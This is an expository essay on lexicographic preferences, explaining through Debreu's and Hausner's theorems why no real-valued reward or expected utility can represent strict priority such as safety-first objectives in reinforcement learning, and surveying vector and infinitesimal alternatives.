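# Lexicographic preferences and why real-valued rewards cannot represent them

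## Lexicographic orders, utility functions and rewards

A lexicographic preference ranks options by several criteria in a fixed order of importance. Each criterion matters only if the options are exactly equal on all the more important ones. The name comes from lexicography, the making of dictionaries, because *azure* is listed before *baby* on the strength of its first letter, whatever letters follow. In economics, lexicographic preferences are the classic example of consistent preferences that no numerical utility function can represent.

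Lexicographic preferences also matter in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Designers may want one objective, often safety, to come before every other. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics as an example. Asimov's robots must not harm people, must obey orders unless that would harm people, and may protect themselves only within those limits. They write that, in general, there is no straightforward way to encode such a task in a single reward without sometimes giving the agent a reason to put a less important objective first.

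### Preferences and strict priority

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe a preference through an imaginary questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, a person answers that she prefers x, prefers y, or finds them equally desirable. The notation x ≽ y means that she finds x at least as desirable as y. Her preference is *complete* if x ≽ y or y ≽ x (or both) for every pair. It is *transitive* if x ≽ y and y ≽ z imply x ≽ z, which excludes cycles.

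Some sensible-looking rules fail these conditions. A parent who ranks one outing above another only when all her children agree has an incomplete preference, because she can't rank outings they disagree about. A person who lets a majority of three criteria settle each comparison can end up preferring a to b, b to c and c to a. A lexicographic preference, which ranks options by priority, avoids both problems. In Osborne and Rubinstein's example, a buyer compares computers by memory size and breaks ties by screen resolution. If her ranking on each feature is complete and transitive, so is her overall ranking.

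*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines the lexicographic order for vectors of any length. A vector u ranks above v if u has the larger entry at the first position where they differ. So (0.3, 0.1) ranks above (0.2, 0.9), which ranks above (0.2, 0.8). This order gives the first entry *strict priority* over the second, meaning that no gain in the second entry, however large, makes up for a loss in the first, however small. The second entry matters only when the first entries are exactly equal. If they differ by even a billionth, the first entries alone decide the ranking.

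### Utility functions and lotteries

A utility function u assigns a real number to every option. It *represents* a preference if u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if u represents a preference, 3u − 7 and every other increasing function of u also represent it. Every preference over a finite set of options has a utility function, because we can assign 1 to the worst options, 2 to the next worst, and so on.

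Lexicographic preferences over finite sets are no exception. Osborne and Rubinstein imagine a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats and a visitor who wants above all to sit as far back as possible, and within a row as far to the left as possible, near the exit. With rows numbered from the screen and columns from the left, the function

u = 50 × row − column + 1

represents her preference exactly, running from 1 for the seat at the front right to 2,000 for the seat at the back left. Moving one row back adds 50, while the best possible change of column adds only 49, so a better column never outweighs a worse row. The construction depends on the rows coming in whole steps. If both coordinates can take any value between 0 and 1, no utility function of any shape represents the lexicographic order, a result that Osborne and Rubinstein trace to Debreu in 1954.

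A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes. Osborne and Rubinstein give the examples of a raffle ticket that wins a car with probability 0.001, and a holiday with a 0.3 chance of grey weather and a 0.7 chance of sunshine. The standard way to rank lotteries is by *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities assigned to the outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. The sizes of the utilities then matter as well as their order. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 6 and 10. A fair coin toss between the worst and the best has expected utility 5, so a person should choose the middle outcome over the toss. If the middle outcome has utility 4 instead, she should choose the toss, although her ranking of the three outcomes has not changed.

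### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models an agent's situation as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The environment then produces a reward and a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A reward that depends only on the current step is called a *Markov reward*.

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the model with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. The two states are high battery and low battery. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

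A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is "when the battery is low, search with probability 0.2 and recharge otherwise". The *return* is the total reward that the agent collects, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever gives a return of 10. The *expected return* of a policy is the average of G over the chance events in the environment and in the policy itself. The *action value* q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Many learning algorithms work by estimating action values, because an agent that knows them for the best policy can act well over the long run simply by picking the action with the highest value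 in each state.

Choosing a policy also means choosing a lottery. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains that a policy and an environment together produce a probability distribution over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Because a policy can take an action with any probability from 0 to 1, even the can-collecting robot has a continuum of policies, which cannot be numbered one by one.

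### Several objectives at once

The robot's reward combines two concerns, collecting cans and avoiding rescues. With 1 for a can and −3 for a rescue, three cans offset one rescue (ignoring discounting), and the robot will risk a flat battery whenever the extra cans outweigh that risk at this rate. An owner who considered a stranded robot a serious problem could raise the penalty to 30 or 300, but 30 or 300 cans would then offset one rescue.

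An alternative is to keep the objectives separate. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) defines a multi-objective MDP as one with a *vector reward*, which has one entry per objective. In its example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, the entries might record power output, unmet demand for irrigation, and floods. The expected return of a policy is then also a vector. Vectors alone give a partial order over policies. If one policy produces more power than another but also more floods, neither is better on every objective, and a further rule is needed to choose between them.

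*Scalarization* settles it by turning the vector into one number. The commonest form is a weighted sum,

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … ,

where V₁, V₂ and so on are the expected returns for the separate objectives and the weights are positive. When the objectives share a discount rate, it makes no difference whether one weights the expected returns at the end or the rewards at every step. A weighted sum therefore leads back to an ordinary MDP with a *scalar reward*, one real number per step. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) draws the consequence that, in theory, weighted objectives gain nothing over a single reward function, although in practice a designer may find several simple objectives easier to specify than one complicated reward.

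Hayes and colleagues describe how designers usually choose the numbers. For the reservoir, designers might set a large penalty for floods, a positive reward for power and a small penalty for each step without enough irrigation water. They then train the agent, look at its behaviour, and change the numbers until they find it acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process". The effect of a weight is hard to predict. For instance, doubling the weight on power need not double the power generated.

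A *lexicographic MDP* also has a vector reward, but one compares the vectors of expected returns lexicographically. This completes the partial order without any rate of exchange between the objectives. The expected returns are averages over possible runs, so if the first objective is to avoid disaster, a one per cent chance of disaster affects a policy's first entry even when a particular run goes well.

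### Three policies

Suppose an agent has two objectives, avoiding serious harm and doing well at some task, and three policies to choose from.

| Policy | Probability of serious harm | Task value | Rank under strict priority for avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.010 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0.011 | 100 | 3 |

The probabilities are easy to express as vector rewards. Shakerinava and colleagues set the first entry to −1 for a single unsafe outcome and 0 for all safe outcomes, so the expected first entry is minus the probability of harm. The three policies then have the vectors (−0.010, 1), (−0.010, 5) and (−0.011, 100), where larger values are better in both entries.

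A and B have exactly the same probability of harm, so task value breaks the tie and B ranks above A. Under strict priority, C ranks last because its probability of harm is higher, although the difference is only one in a thousand and C's task value is twenty times that of B. C would stay last even with a task value of a million. Similarly, if B's probability of harm rose from 0.010 to 0.010001, A would overtake it.

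Skalse and colleagues define the best policy under such an order by successive elimination. They first keep only the policies with the highest expected return on the first objective, which removes C. Of these, they keep only the ones with the highest expected return on the second, which removes A and leaves B. Finding this best policy is easier than ranking all the policies correctly, since a scoring rule could put B first and still rank A and C in the wrong order.

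With three policies, a single number per policy is enough for both tasks. The scores 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C represent the whole order, and so does a weighted sum with a heavy enough penalty on harm. The difficulty begins when one scalar reward has to reproduce the order over every policy an agent could follow, including those that randomise between actions.

### The reward hypothesis

A basic assumption of reinforcement learning depends partly on whether a single number can represent strict priorities. Richard Sutton stated this assumption, the *reward hypothesis*, in 2004. On this view, we can understand every goal or purpose as an attempt to make the expected total of a scalar reward as large as possible. Sutton and Barto defend the hypothesis by pointing to its record in practice. Researchers have trained robots to walk by rewarding forward motion, and to escape mazes by giving a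 reward of −1 for every step. For chess, the natural rewards are 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field and argues that researchers should relax them.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Bowling and colleagues point out that if he was right, and if every goal amounts to maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

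Researchers disagree about whether a scalar reward can represent conflicting objectives. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that reward maximisation is enough to account for intelligence. They acknowledged that an agent can have several objectives, but answered that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a scalar may not be adequate for an agent to maximise its true utility, whereas an agent with vector rewards can optimise any measure of utility directly. Skalse and Abate go further in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, naming multi-objective tasks as one of three classes of task that no scalar Markov reward can express. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference over lotteries of histories, and ask what conditions the preference must meet for some reward to rank every pair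 of policies as the preference does, without affirming or rejecting the reward hypothesis.

Strict priority is a good test case because it is easy to state, complete and transitive, and because people ask for it when they say that safety comes first. If a scalar reward could represent it, a designer who wanted safety first would only need to find the right penalty and could then use any standard algorithm. If no scalar reward can, strict priority is a counterexample to the hypothesis, at least for anyone who accepts it as a goal. The designer would then have to use vector rewards and algorithms built for them, or accept a scalar reward under which a large enough gain on the task can sometimes justify slightly more risk of harm.

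## Why no real-valued function represents a lexicographic order

One number per policy was enough to rank three policies, but the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that it is not enough when both objectives vary continuously.

His proof relies on the difference between two sizes of infinity. A set is *countable* if its members can be arranged in a list that includes every one of them. The rational numbers (fractions) are countable, because one can list the positive fractions whose numerator and denominator add up to 2, then to 3, then to 4, and so on, putting zero first and following each positive fraction with its negative. The real numbers between 0 and 1 are *uncountable*. Given any list of them, one can write a decimal between 0 and 1, made of 4s and 5s, that differs from the first number in its first decimal place, from the second number in its second, and so on. This decimal differs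 from every number on the list, so the list is incomplete.

### Debreu's proof

Let the options be all pairs (x, y) with both entries between 0 and 1, and suppose that some function u represents the lexicographic order. This leads to a contradiction in four steps, and Dean gives much the same proof in *Utility Maximization 2*.

1. Fix a value of x. The point (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). The numbers between them form an interval I(x) of positive length.
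2. Take any larger value x′. The point (x′, 0) ranks above (x, 1), because the first entry decides. So u(x′, 0) is greater than u(x, 1), and the whole of I(x′) lies above the whole of I(x). Intervals for different values of x never overlap.
3. Every interval of positive length contains a rational number. For each x, let q(x) be the earliest rational in some fixed list that falls inside I(x). Since the intervals do not overlap, different values of x have different rationals.
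4. Each real number between 0 and 1 now has a rational number of its own. Putting the reals in the order of their rationals would make a list of them, and no such list exists. So u does not exist either.

The impossibility also follows from counting intervals. Suppose all the values of u lie between 0 and 1. At most ten non-overlapping intervals in that range can have a length of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have a length of 1/100 or more, and so on. Every interval of positive length is eventually counted this way, so there are only countably many of them. A utility function for the lexicographic order would need a separate interval for each value of x, so that u could vary with the second objective, but there are uncountably many values of x.

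### What the proof does not assume

The four-step proof applies to any real-valued function u, including one that is discontinuous, has no formula, or grows arbitrarily fast. Restricting u to a fixed range makes no difference, because one can squeeze any unbounded utility into a bounded range without changing the order. The result also holds when the objectives are bounded. *Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* (2024) uses the lexicographic order on the open unit square as an example of an order without a utility function. The proof does not involve probabilities. It needs only two values of y, so the result holds even if the second objective merely records whether a task is done.

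A shorter argument, from continuity, rules out only continuous utility functions. A preference is continuous if, whenever each xₙ is at least as good as yₙ and both sequences converge, the limit of xₙ is at least as good as the limit of yₙ. The lexicographic order is not continuous, because (0.5 + 1/n, 0) ranks above (0.5, 1) for every n, but its limit (0.5, 0) ranks below (0.5, 1). Dean shows that a preference with a continuous utility function must itself be continuous, so the lexicographic order has no continuous u. Some discontinuous preferences do have a utility function. For example, a person who cares only whether x reaches 0.5 has utility 1 when x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so we need Debreu's intervals to exclude every u for the lexicographic order.

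Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises a finance text by Fama and Miller for asserting that completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function, and points out that this is false even for a single good. One example on a line ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero and breaks ties in favour of the positive number. Every x above zero then ranks just above −x, which gives one interval for each x, and the same proof applies.

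Lexicographic preferences can also rank pairs by functions of their coordinates. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, considers rankings that order pairs by a function f(a, b) first and by g(a, b) second. In one of his examples, f is the sum a + b and g is ab/(a + b), so among pairs with the same total, the more even split ranks higher. The pairs (3, 3) and (2, 4) both add up to 6, but (3, 3) ranks higher because its g is 1.5, against about 1.33 for (2, 4). This ranking has no utility function either. Banerjee's conditions for ruling one out amount to requiring that g break ties at uncountably many values of f. If g only repeats f, it breaks no ties, and f alone is a utility function.

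### The exact boundary

A preference over uncountably many options can still have a utility function, as when points (x, y) are ranked by x + y. A complete and transitive preference has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set D of options such that, whenever x is strictly better than y, some d in D satisfies two conditions: x is at least as good as d, and d is at least as good as y. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits this result to Birkhoff in 1948 and Debreu in 1954. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) calls the requirement that such a D exist *Debreu separability*.

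The definition in *The infinite information gap between mathematical and physical representations* (2022) explicitly allows the member d to tie with x or y, or to be one of them. If d had to lie strictly between x and y, the whole numbers would fail the condition, because no whole number lies strictly between 3 and 4.

To see why such a set is enough, list its members as d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and give dₙ the weight 2⁻ⁿ. Then define

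u(x) = (total weight of all dₙ with x ≽ dₙ) + (total weight of all dₙ with x ≻ dₙ).

Both totals are finite, because the weights add up to at most 1, and neither total can fall as x improves. If x ≻ y, some dₙ lies between them. If dₙ is strictly better than y, its weight counts toward the first total for x but not for y. If dₙ ties with y, its weight counts toward the second total for x but not for y. In both cases, u(x) > u(y).

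The proof of the converse reuses Debreu's trick with rationals. Given a utility function u, we can pick one option with a utility between p and q for every pair of rationals p < q where such an option exists. These options form a countable set that separates any two options with a third strictly between them. For each remaining pair, there is a gap in the values of u between the two options' utilities. These gaps are non-overlapping intervals, so there are countably many, and adding an option at each end of every gap completes D.

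No countable set D has a member between every two points of the lexicographic plane. For any real x, every point ranked between (x, 0) and (x, 1) has first coordinate x, so D would need a different member for each of the uncountably many values of x. For example, no point with rational coordinates ranks between (1/√2, 0) and (1/√2, 1), even though such points come arbitrarily close to every point in the plane.

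A preference can rank every pair of points in the plane without ties and still have a utility function, so the absence of ties is not the obstacle either. Mandler constructs such preferences by generalising Cantor's one-to-one maps from the plane to the line. Interleaving decimal digits shows how this can work. The point (0.31, 0.90) becomes 0.3910, and (0.32, 0.10) becomes 0.3120. Every point has its own number, so there are no ties. But the first of these two points has the higher number despite its lower first coordinate. The leading digits of both objectives count for more than the later digits of either, so the first objective no longer has strict priority.

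### When a utility function exists

If the set of options is countable, it can serve as D, so every complete and transitive preference over it has a utility function. Dean constructs one by listing the options and giving each in turn a rational number that matches its rank among the options already numbered. Such a number always exists because there is another rational between any two.

Zheng states in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences* that if each objective takes infinitely many real values and every combination is possible, a utility function exists exactly when every objective except the last takes only countably many values. The last may take any real value. A utility function can therefore exist when the first objective is the number of accidents, but not when it is the probability of an accident and that probability can take every value in an interval.

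When x is a whole number and y any real number, Zheng gives the utility

u(x, y) = x + arctan(y)/π.

The second term lies strictly between −½ and ½, so no change in y can offset a one-unit change in x. For example, u(3, 1,000,000) is about 3.4999997, and u(4, −1,000,000) is about 3.5000003.

The rationals between 0 and 1 are also countable, but they have no smallest step, so this formula fails for them. Instead, list them as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, and reserve an interval of length 2⁻ᵏ for qₖ. If x is the number qₗ and y lies between 0 and 1, let

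u(x, y) = (sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all k with qₖ < x) + ½ · 2⁻ˡ · y.

Moving from x to any larger rational adds at least 2⁻ˡ, and y contributes at most half of that. (Zheng's formula for this case sums over the rationals that come earlier in the list instead of the smaller ones, so it ranks them by their place in the list.) The construction with the smaller rationals is correct but has little practical use, because for the hundredth rational, the entire range of the second objective must fit into an interval of about 4 × 10⁻³¹. The method fails if x can be any real between 0 and 1, because uncountably many positive lengths cannot have a finite sum.

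### Do computers escape the theorem?

Debreu's theorem does not rule out a utility function for ranking fixed options on a computer, because a computer stores finitely many numbers and a finite set always has a utility function. A 64-bit number has at most 2⁶⁴ values, so a pair of them has at most 2¹²⁸. However, a single score needs 128 bits to tell all the pairs apart, as many as the pair itself. The obvious way to build the score is to write the rank of the first entry followed by the rank of the second, which stores the whole vector in one number.

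Uncertainty brings the problem back, because an agent then compares averages, and a utility that ranks outcomes correctly may still rank gambles incorrectly. Suppose the utility is x + arctan(y)/π, and the agent chooses between the sure outcome (3, 400) and a fair coin toss between (3, 0) and (3, 1,000). The toss has the same first entry and a higher average second entry, 500 against 400, so a lexicographic comparison of average vectors favors it. But its expected utility is only about 3.25, while the sure outcome has about 3.50. The arctangent preserves the ranking of outcomes but compresses large values of y, which distorts the averages. When probabilities can take any value, three outcomes can be enough to rule out every assignment of utilities.

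Randomising also recreates the continuum that Debreu's proof needs. The safety reward used for the three policies is −1 for harm and 0 otherwise, so if an agent can cause harm with any probability p, its expected safety reward can be any value from −1 to 0. If the agent can also choose whether to do a task at each value of p, its options have the form used in the proof, even though each reward has only two possible values.

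Rounding the probabilities makes the set finite again, so a weighted sum with a large enough weight can represent the order. If the smallest difference in probability is δ and the second objective runs from 0 to 1, the weight on the first objective must exceed 1/δ. With probabilities in steps of 2⁻⁵³, a common resolution for random-number generators, the weight must exceed 9 × 10¹⁵. An ordinary 64-bit floating-point score of that size cannot store fractions, so most of the second objective is lost to rounding. *A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (Fiaschi and Cococcioni, 2021) warns of the same loss of precision when weights differ too much. It adds that nobody knows the right weights in advance, because they depend on the ranges of the objectives and on the optimal solution.

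### Vectors and transfinite sequences

The vector (x, y) represents the lexicographic order on the plane. In 1960, the economist John Chipman held that utility is by nature a vector, not a real number, as *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024) recounts. A real-valued utility requires a countable order-dense set of options, and Chipman saw no intuitive economic reason to require one.

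Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, state his result in full generality. Every complete and transitive preference can be represented by sequences of real numbers in lexicographic order, provided the sequences may be *transfinite*, meaning that they may continue past infinitely many entries.

Mandler shows how to build such sequences from zeros and ones. The sequence for an option x has one entry for each option z, which is 1 if x is at least as good as z and 0 otherwise. The entries follow an order, the same for every option, in which every nonempty collection of entries has a first member. To compare x with y, we look at the first entry where their sequences differ. If x ≻ y, the sequences differ at least at the entry for z = x, which is 1 in x's sequence and 0 in y's. Because the preference is transitive, x's sequence has a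 1 wherever y's does, so x has the 1 at the first entry where they differ.

If a preference has a utility function u, countably many questions are enough to determine it, because we can ask whether u(x) is at least r for each rational r. The lexicographic order on the plane has no such u, and the general construction uses one question per point. Mandler still considers lexicographic preferences easy to represent, because n real-valued criteria are enough for n objectives. He argues that having a utility function is a poor test of how simple a preference is.

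How practical these sequences are for a learning algorithm depends on their length. A vector with two entries takes twice the storage of a single number, and a program can easily add, average and compare such vectors. But the program no longer has a single number to maximise, and an error of a millionth in the first entry can reverse a comparison regardless of the second. Transfinite sequences are useful only in proofs, because no machine can store one in general, and the theorem that guarantees a suitable order for the questions gives no method for finding it. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, uses transfinite sequences to represent preferences over lotteries without assuming continuity.

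### Infinitesimals

One can also keep a single number per option and enlarge the number system. The real numbers have the *Archimedean property*: if you add any positive number to itself often enough, the total exceeds any other number you name. Strict priority conflicts with this, since no multiple of (0, 1) ever ranks above (1, 0). An *infinitesimal* is a number ε that is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, proves that

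u(x, y) = x + εy

represents the lexicographic order on the plane. If x is greater than x′, the difference x − x′ is a positive real number, and εy′ − εy is too small to cancel it. If x equals x′, the order of εy and εy′ decides, and this is the order of y and y′. Any positive infinitesimal will do, and a third objective can be given the weight ε².

The three policies for avoiding harm then have the utilities −0.010 + ε, −0.010 + 5ε and −0.011 + 100ε. Policy B's utility exceeds C's by 0.001 − 95ε, which is positive.

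Some number systems have infinitesimals, but not all of these systems are usable. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) compares three of them as sources of rewards for reinforcement learning.

- *Formal Laurent series* are sums of powers of ε with real coefficients. To compare two of them, one looks for the first coefficient that differs, so they are lexicographic vectors with arithmetic added. Alexander considers them fairly practical for simple environments.
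- *Hyperreal numbers* are the usual choice in nonstandard analysis, the branch of mathematics that does calculus with infinitesimals. The construction that Alexander describes depends on an object called a free ultrafilter. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and also that nobody can exhibit one, which in his view severely limits hyperreal rewards in practice, if it does not rule them out.
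- *Surreal numbers* contain both of the other systems and need no ultrafilter, but all except the simplest require elaborate symbolic software.

Alexander also argues that a very large finite reward is no substitute for an infinite one. Suppose an agent has two buttons. The red one always gives a reward of 1. The blue one gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th, 16th press and so on, and nothing on other presses. If the infinite reward is replaced by a million, then after the 1,048,576th press the agent must press blue another 1,048,576 times for its next million. The same number of red presses would give 1,048,576, so the agent switches to red, which it would never do if the blue reward were infinite. A designer could double the blue reward each time, but Alexander replies that this works only because we understand the two buttons completely. The example depends on waits that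 grow without limit. If the designer knew the longest possible wait, a large enough finite reward would keep the agent on blue.

Programs can already calculate with infinitesimals in some settings. Fiaschi and Cococcioni's 2021 method solves linear and quadratic optimisation problems with several ranked objectives in a single run by giving the lower-ranked ones infinitesimal weights. The usual alternative is to optimise one objective at a time and add each optimum as a constraint on the next problem, which means solving several problems of increasing difficulty.

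Neural networks are harder, because their parameters have to remain real numbers. *Informed Deep Hierarchical Classification* (Fiaschi and Cococcioni, 2024) trains networks to sort images first into broad classes and then into finer ones. The total loss (the error that training reduces) is L₁ + εL₂, where L₁ measures errors on the broad classes, L₂ measures errors on the finer ones, and ε is infinitesimal. Training normally changes the parameters by a small step against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Here the gradient is partly infinitesimal, so an ordinary step would give the parameters values that aren't real numbers. Dropping the infinitesimal part would remove the influence of L₂ on the parameters that both tasks share.

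Fiaschi and Cococcioni prove that once L₁ is at a local minimum, a real step against the gradient of L₂ improves the total only if it leaves L₁ unchanged. They therefore project the gradient of L₂, removing the part that would affect L₁. If the gradient of L₂ is (3, 4) and L₁ changes only in the first direction, the projection leaves (0, 4). The program then needs no infinitesimals, only ordinary losses and a rule for which takes precedence. On three standard image datasets, the networks did about as well as an established design or better, with far fewer parameters.

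However, the protection of L₁ is only approximate. The proof assumes the network is linear over each step, so a step of ordinary size can still raise L₁ slightly. Under strict priority, no improvement in L₂ compensates for that increase.

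## How uncertainty defeats scalar utility even with three outcomes

A finite set of options always has a utility function, so Debreu's theorem does not apply to it. But an agent that acts under uncertainty chooses between lotteries, usually by comparing their expected utilities. Expected utility cannot represent strict priority even with only three outcomes, because strict priority violates one of the axioms behind expected utility.

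### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a preference over lotteries amounts to maximising expected utility exactly when it satisfies four axioms. Shakerinava and colleagues use a version in which αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that yields p with probability α and q otherwise.

- *Completeness* and *transitivity* have the same meaning as before, but apply to lotteries.
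- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion does not change their order. In symbols, q ≽ r exactly when αp + (1 − α)q ≽ αp + (1 − α)r, for every α that is at least 0 and less than 1.
- *Continuity*: if p ≽ q ≽ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

The utilities are real numbers, and choosing a zero and a unit determines all of them, as on a temperature scale. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives machine-checked proofs of the theorem.

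Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads. Independence is often the most controversial of the four axioms, because people violate it in some experiments, but strict priority satisfies it. Suppose we compare lotteries by their expected vectors, in lexicographic order. Mixing both lotteries with a third lottery p, given weight α, multiplies the difference between their vectors by 1 − α. Since 1 − α is positive, the first nonzero entry of the difference keeps its position and sign, so the preference stays the same.

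Continuity is the axiom that lets us measure utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set the utility of Amsterdam to 0 and that of Cardiff to 1, then offer her a lottery between those two cities and raise the chance of Cardiff until she finds the lottery exactly as good as a trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. If no chance makes the lottery and the trip equally good, we cannot assign Bangkok a utility.

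### A good outcome, a plain one and a catastrophe

Suppose there are three outcomes, one good, one plain and one catastrophic, and avoiding the catastrophe has strict priority. The good outcome ranks above the plain one, since neither involves any risk. A gamble that yields the catastrophe with probability p and the good outcome otherwise is better than the plain outcome if p is zero, and worse if p is anything above zero. No value of p makes the two equally good, so strict priority violates continuity.

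To see what goes wrong with the numbers, give the good outcome utility 1, the plain one 0 and the catastrophe −M, where M is as large as you like. The expected utility of the gamble is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−M) = 1 − p(1 + M).

This is positive whenever p is less than 1/(1 + M), so the gamble then beats the plain outcome.

Let M be one million. The break-even probability of catastrophe is then 1/1,000,001, so a gamble with a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe has an expected utility of 0.4999995, which wrongly ranks it above the plain outcome at 0. Raising M to a trillion corrects this ranking by lowering the gamble's expected utility to about −499,999. But a gamble with a one-in-two-trillion chance of catastrophe now has an expected utility of about 0.5, so it is wrongly ranked above the plain outcome too. A large enough M gives the correct ranking for any particular risk p, but no single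 M does so for every p.

We can set the utilities of the plain and good outcomes to 0 and 1 without loss of generality, because we can shift and stretch any three utilities in the right order to have this form. The argument therefore rules out every assignment of real numbers.

Assigning catastrophe a utility of minus infinity does not help either. Every gamble with some chance of catastrophe would then have an expected utility of minus infinity, so a 1 per cent risk would tie with a 99 per cent risk, whereas strict priority ranks the smaller risk higher. An infinite penalty such as −1/ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal, gives these gambles different expected utilities, but it is not a real number.

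Continuity also fails among lotteries that already include the catastrophe. Let X be a fair coin toss between the catastrophe and the good outcome, and Y a fair coin toss between the catastrophe and the plain outcome. X is better than Y. But if we change Y slightly, so that it gives the plain outcome outright with probability one in a billion and otherwise tosses the coin, the new lottery is better than X because it is slightly less likely to end in catastrophe. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, give a similar example in which the bad outcomes are torture and torture plus a dollar.

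The continuity axiom has consequences that many people reject, though it is often treated as a merely technical condition. It implies that you should accept some chance of death for an extra $10, if the chance is small enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues in reply that people who reject this would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Stefánsson points out in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that Nick Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe also violates continuity. Whether such preferences are reasonable is separate from whether a utility can represent them.

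### Hausner's theorem

Melvin Hausner proved that if we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, each outcome still has a utility, but the utility is a vector. The utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' vectors, weighted by their probabilities, and we compare these averages lexicographically. Hausner developed the theory for the RAND Corporation in 1952, according to the essay *VNM expected utility theory*, and published it in 1954.

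The three-outcome case shows where the vector comes from. Let c be the probability of catastrophe and g the probability of the good outcome. These two numbers describe a lottery completely, since the plain outcome has the remaining probability. Moving from one lottery to another changes c by Δc and g by Δg. Independence implies that whether the move is an improvement depends only on the direction of (Δc, Δg), not on its size or the starting lottery.

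With utilities 1, 0 and −M, a change is an improvement if Δg is greater than M × Δc. On a graph of Δc against Δg, the improvements fill one side of a straight line, and changes along the line make no difference. Under strict priority, a change is an improvement if it lowers c, or if it leaves c the same and raises g. The boundary is then the line Δc = 0, and changes along it do make a difference, since raising g is an improvement and lowering g is a loss. Increasing M turns the scalar line towards Δc = 0 without ever reaching it, and the scalar utility misclassifies every change between the two lines.

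Blume and colleagues sketch a proof for any finite number of outcomes that proceeds in the same way:

1. Collect all the changes that are improvements. Adding two improvements gives another improvement, and so does multiplying one by a positive number.
2. A standard theorem of geometry then provides a linear function that is never negative on this collection and is positive somewhere in it. This function is the first entry of the utility.
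3. Keep only the improvements on which the function is zero. They lie in a space with at least one dimension fewer.
4. Repeat with what remains, adding an entry each time, until no improvements are left.

In the example, step 2 gives −Δc as the first entry. The remaining improvements lie on the line Δc = 0, where Δg gives the second entry. The utility of a lottery is therefore (−c, g).

The proof also shows that the vector needs at most n − 1 entries when there are n outcomes. The probabilities add up to 1, so the space of lotteries has n − 1 dimensions and the procedure ends after at most n − 1 rounds. Two outcomes therefore never need more than one entry, so three is the smallest number of outcomes for which a scalar utility can fail.

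Hausner's theorem leaves more freedom in choosing the numbers than the scalar theorem does. We can change the zero and the unit of each entry, and we can also add any multiple of the first entry to the second. This preserves the ranking because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal, and then the added amounts are equal too. We cannot add the second entry to the first, because the lower objective would then influence the higher one. For vectors of any length, the permitted transformations are u ↦ Au + b, where b is a fixed vector and A is a matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros above it.

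### When the vector is finite

With infinitely many outcomes, Hausner's vector may need infinitely many entries. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, notes that the vector has finitely many entries if the space of lotteries is finite-dimensional, but that Hausner's method in general gives no information about its length.

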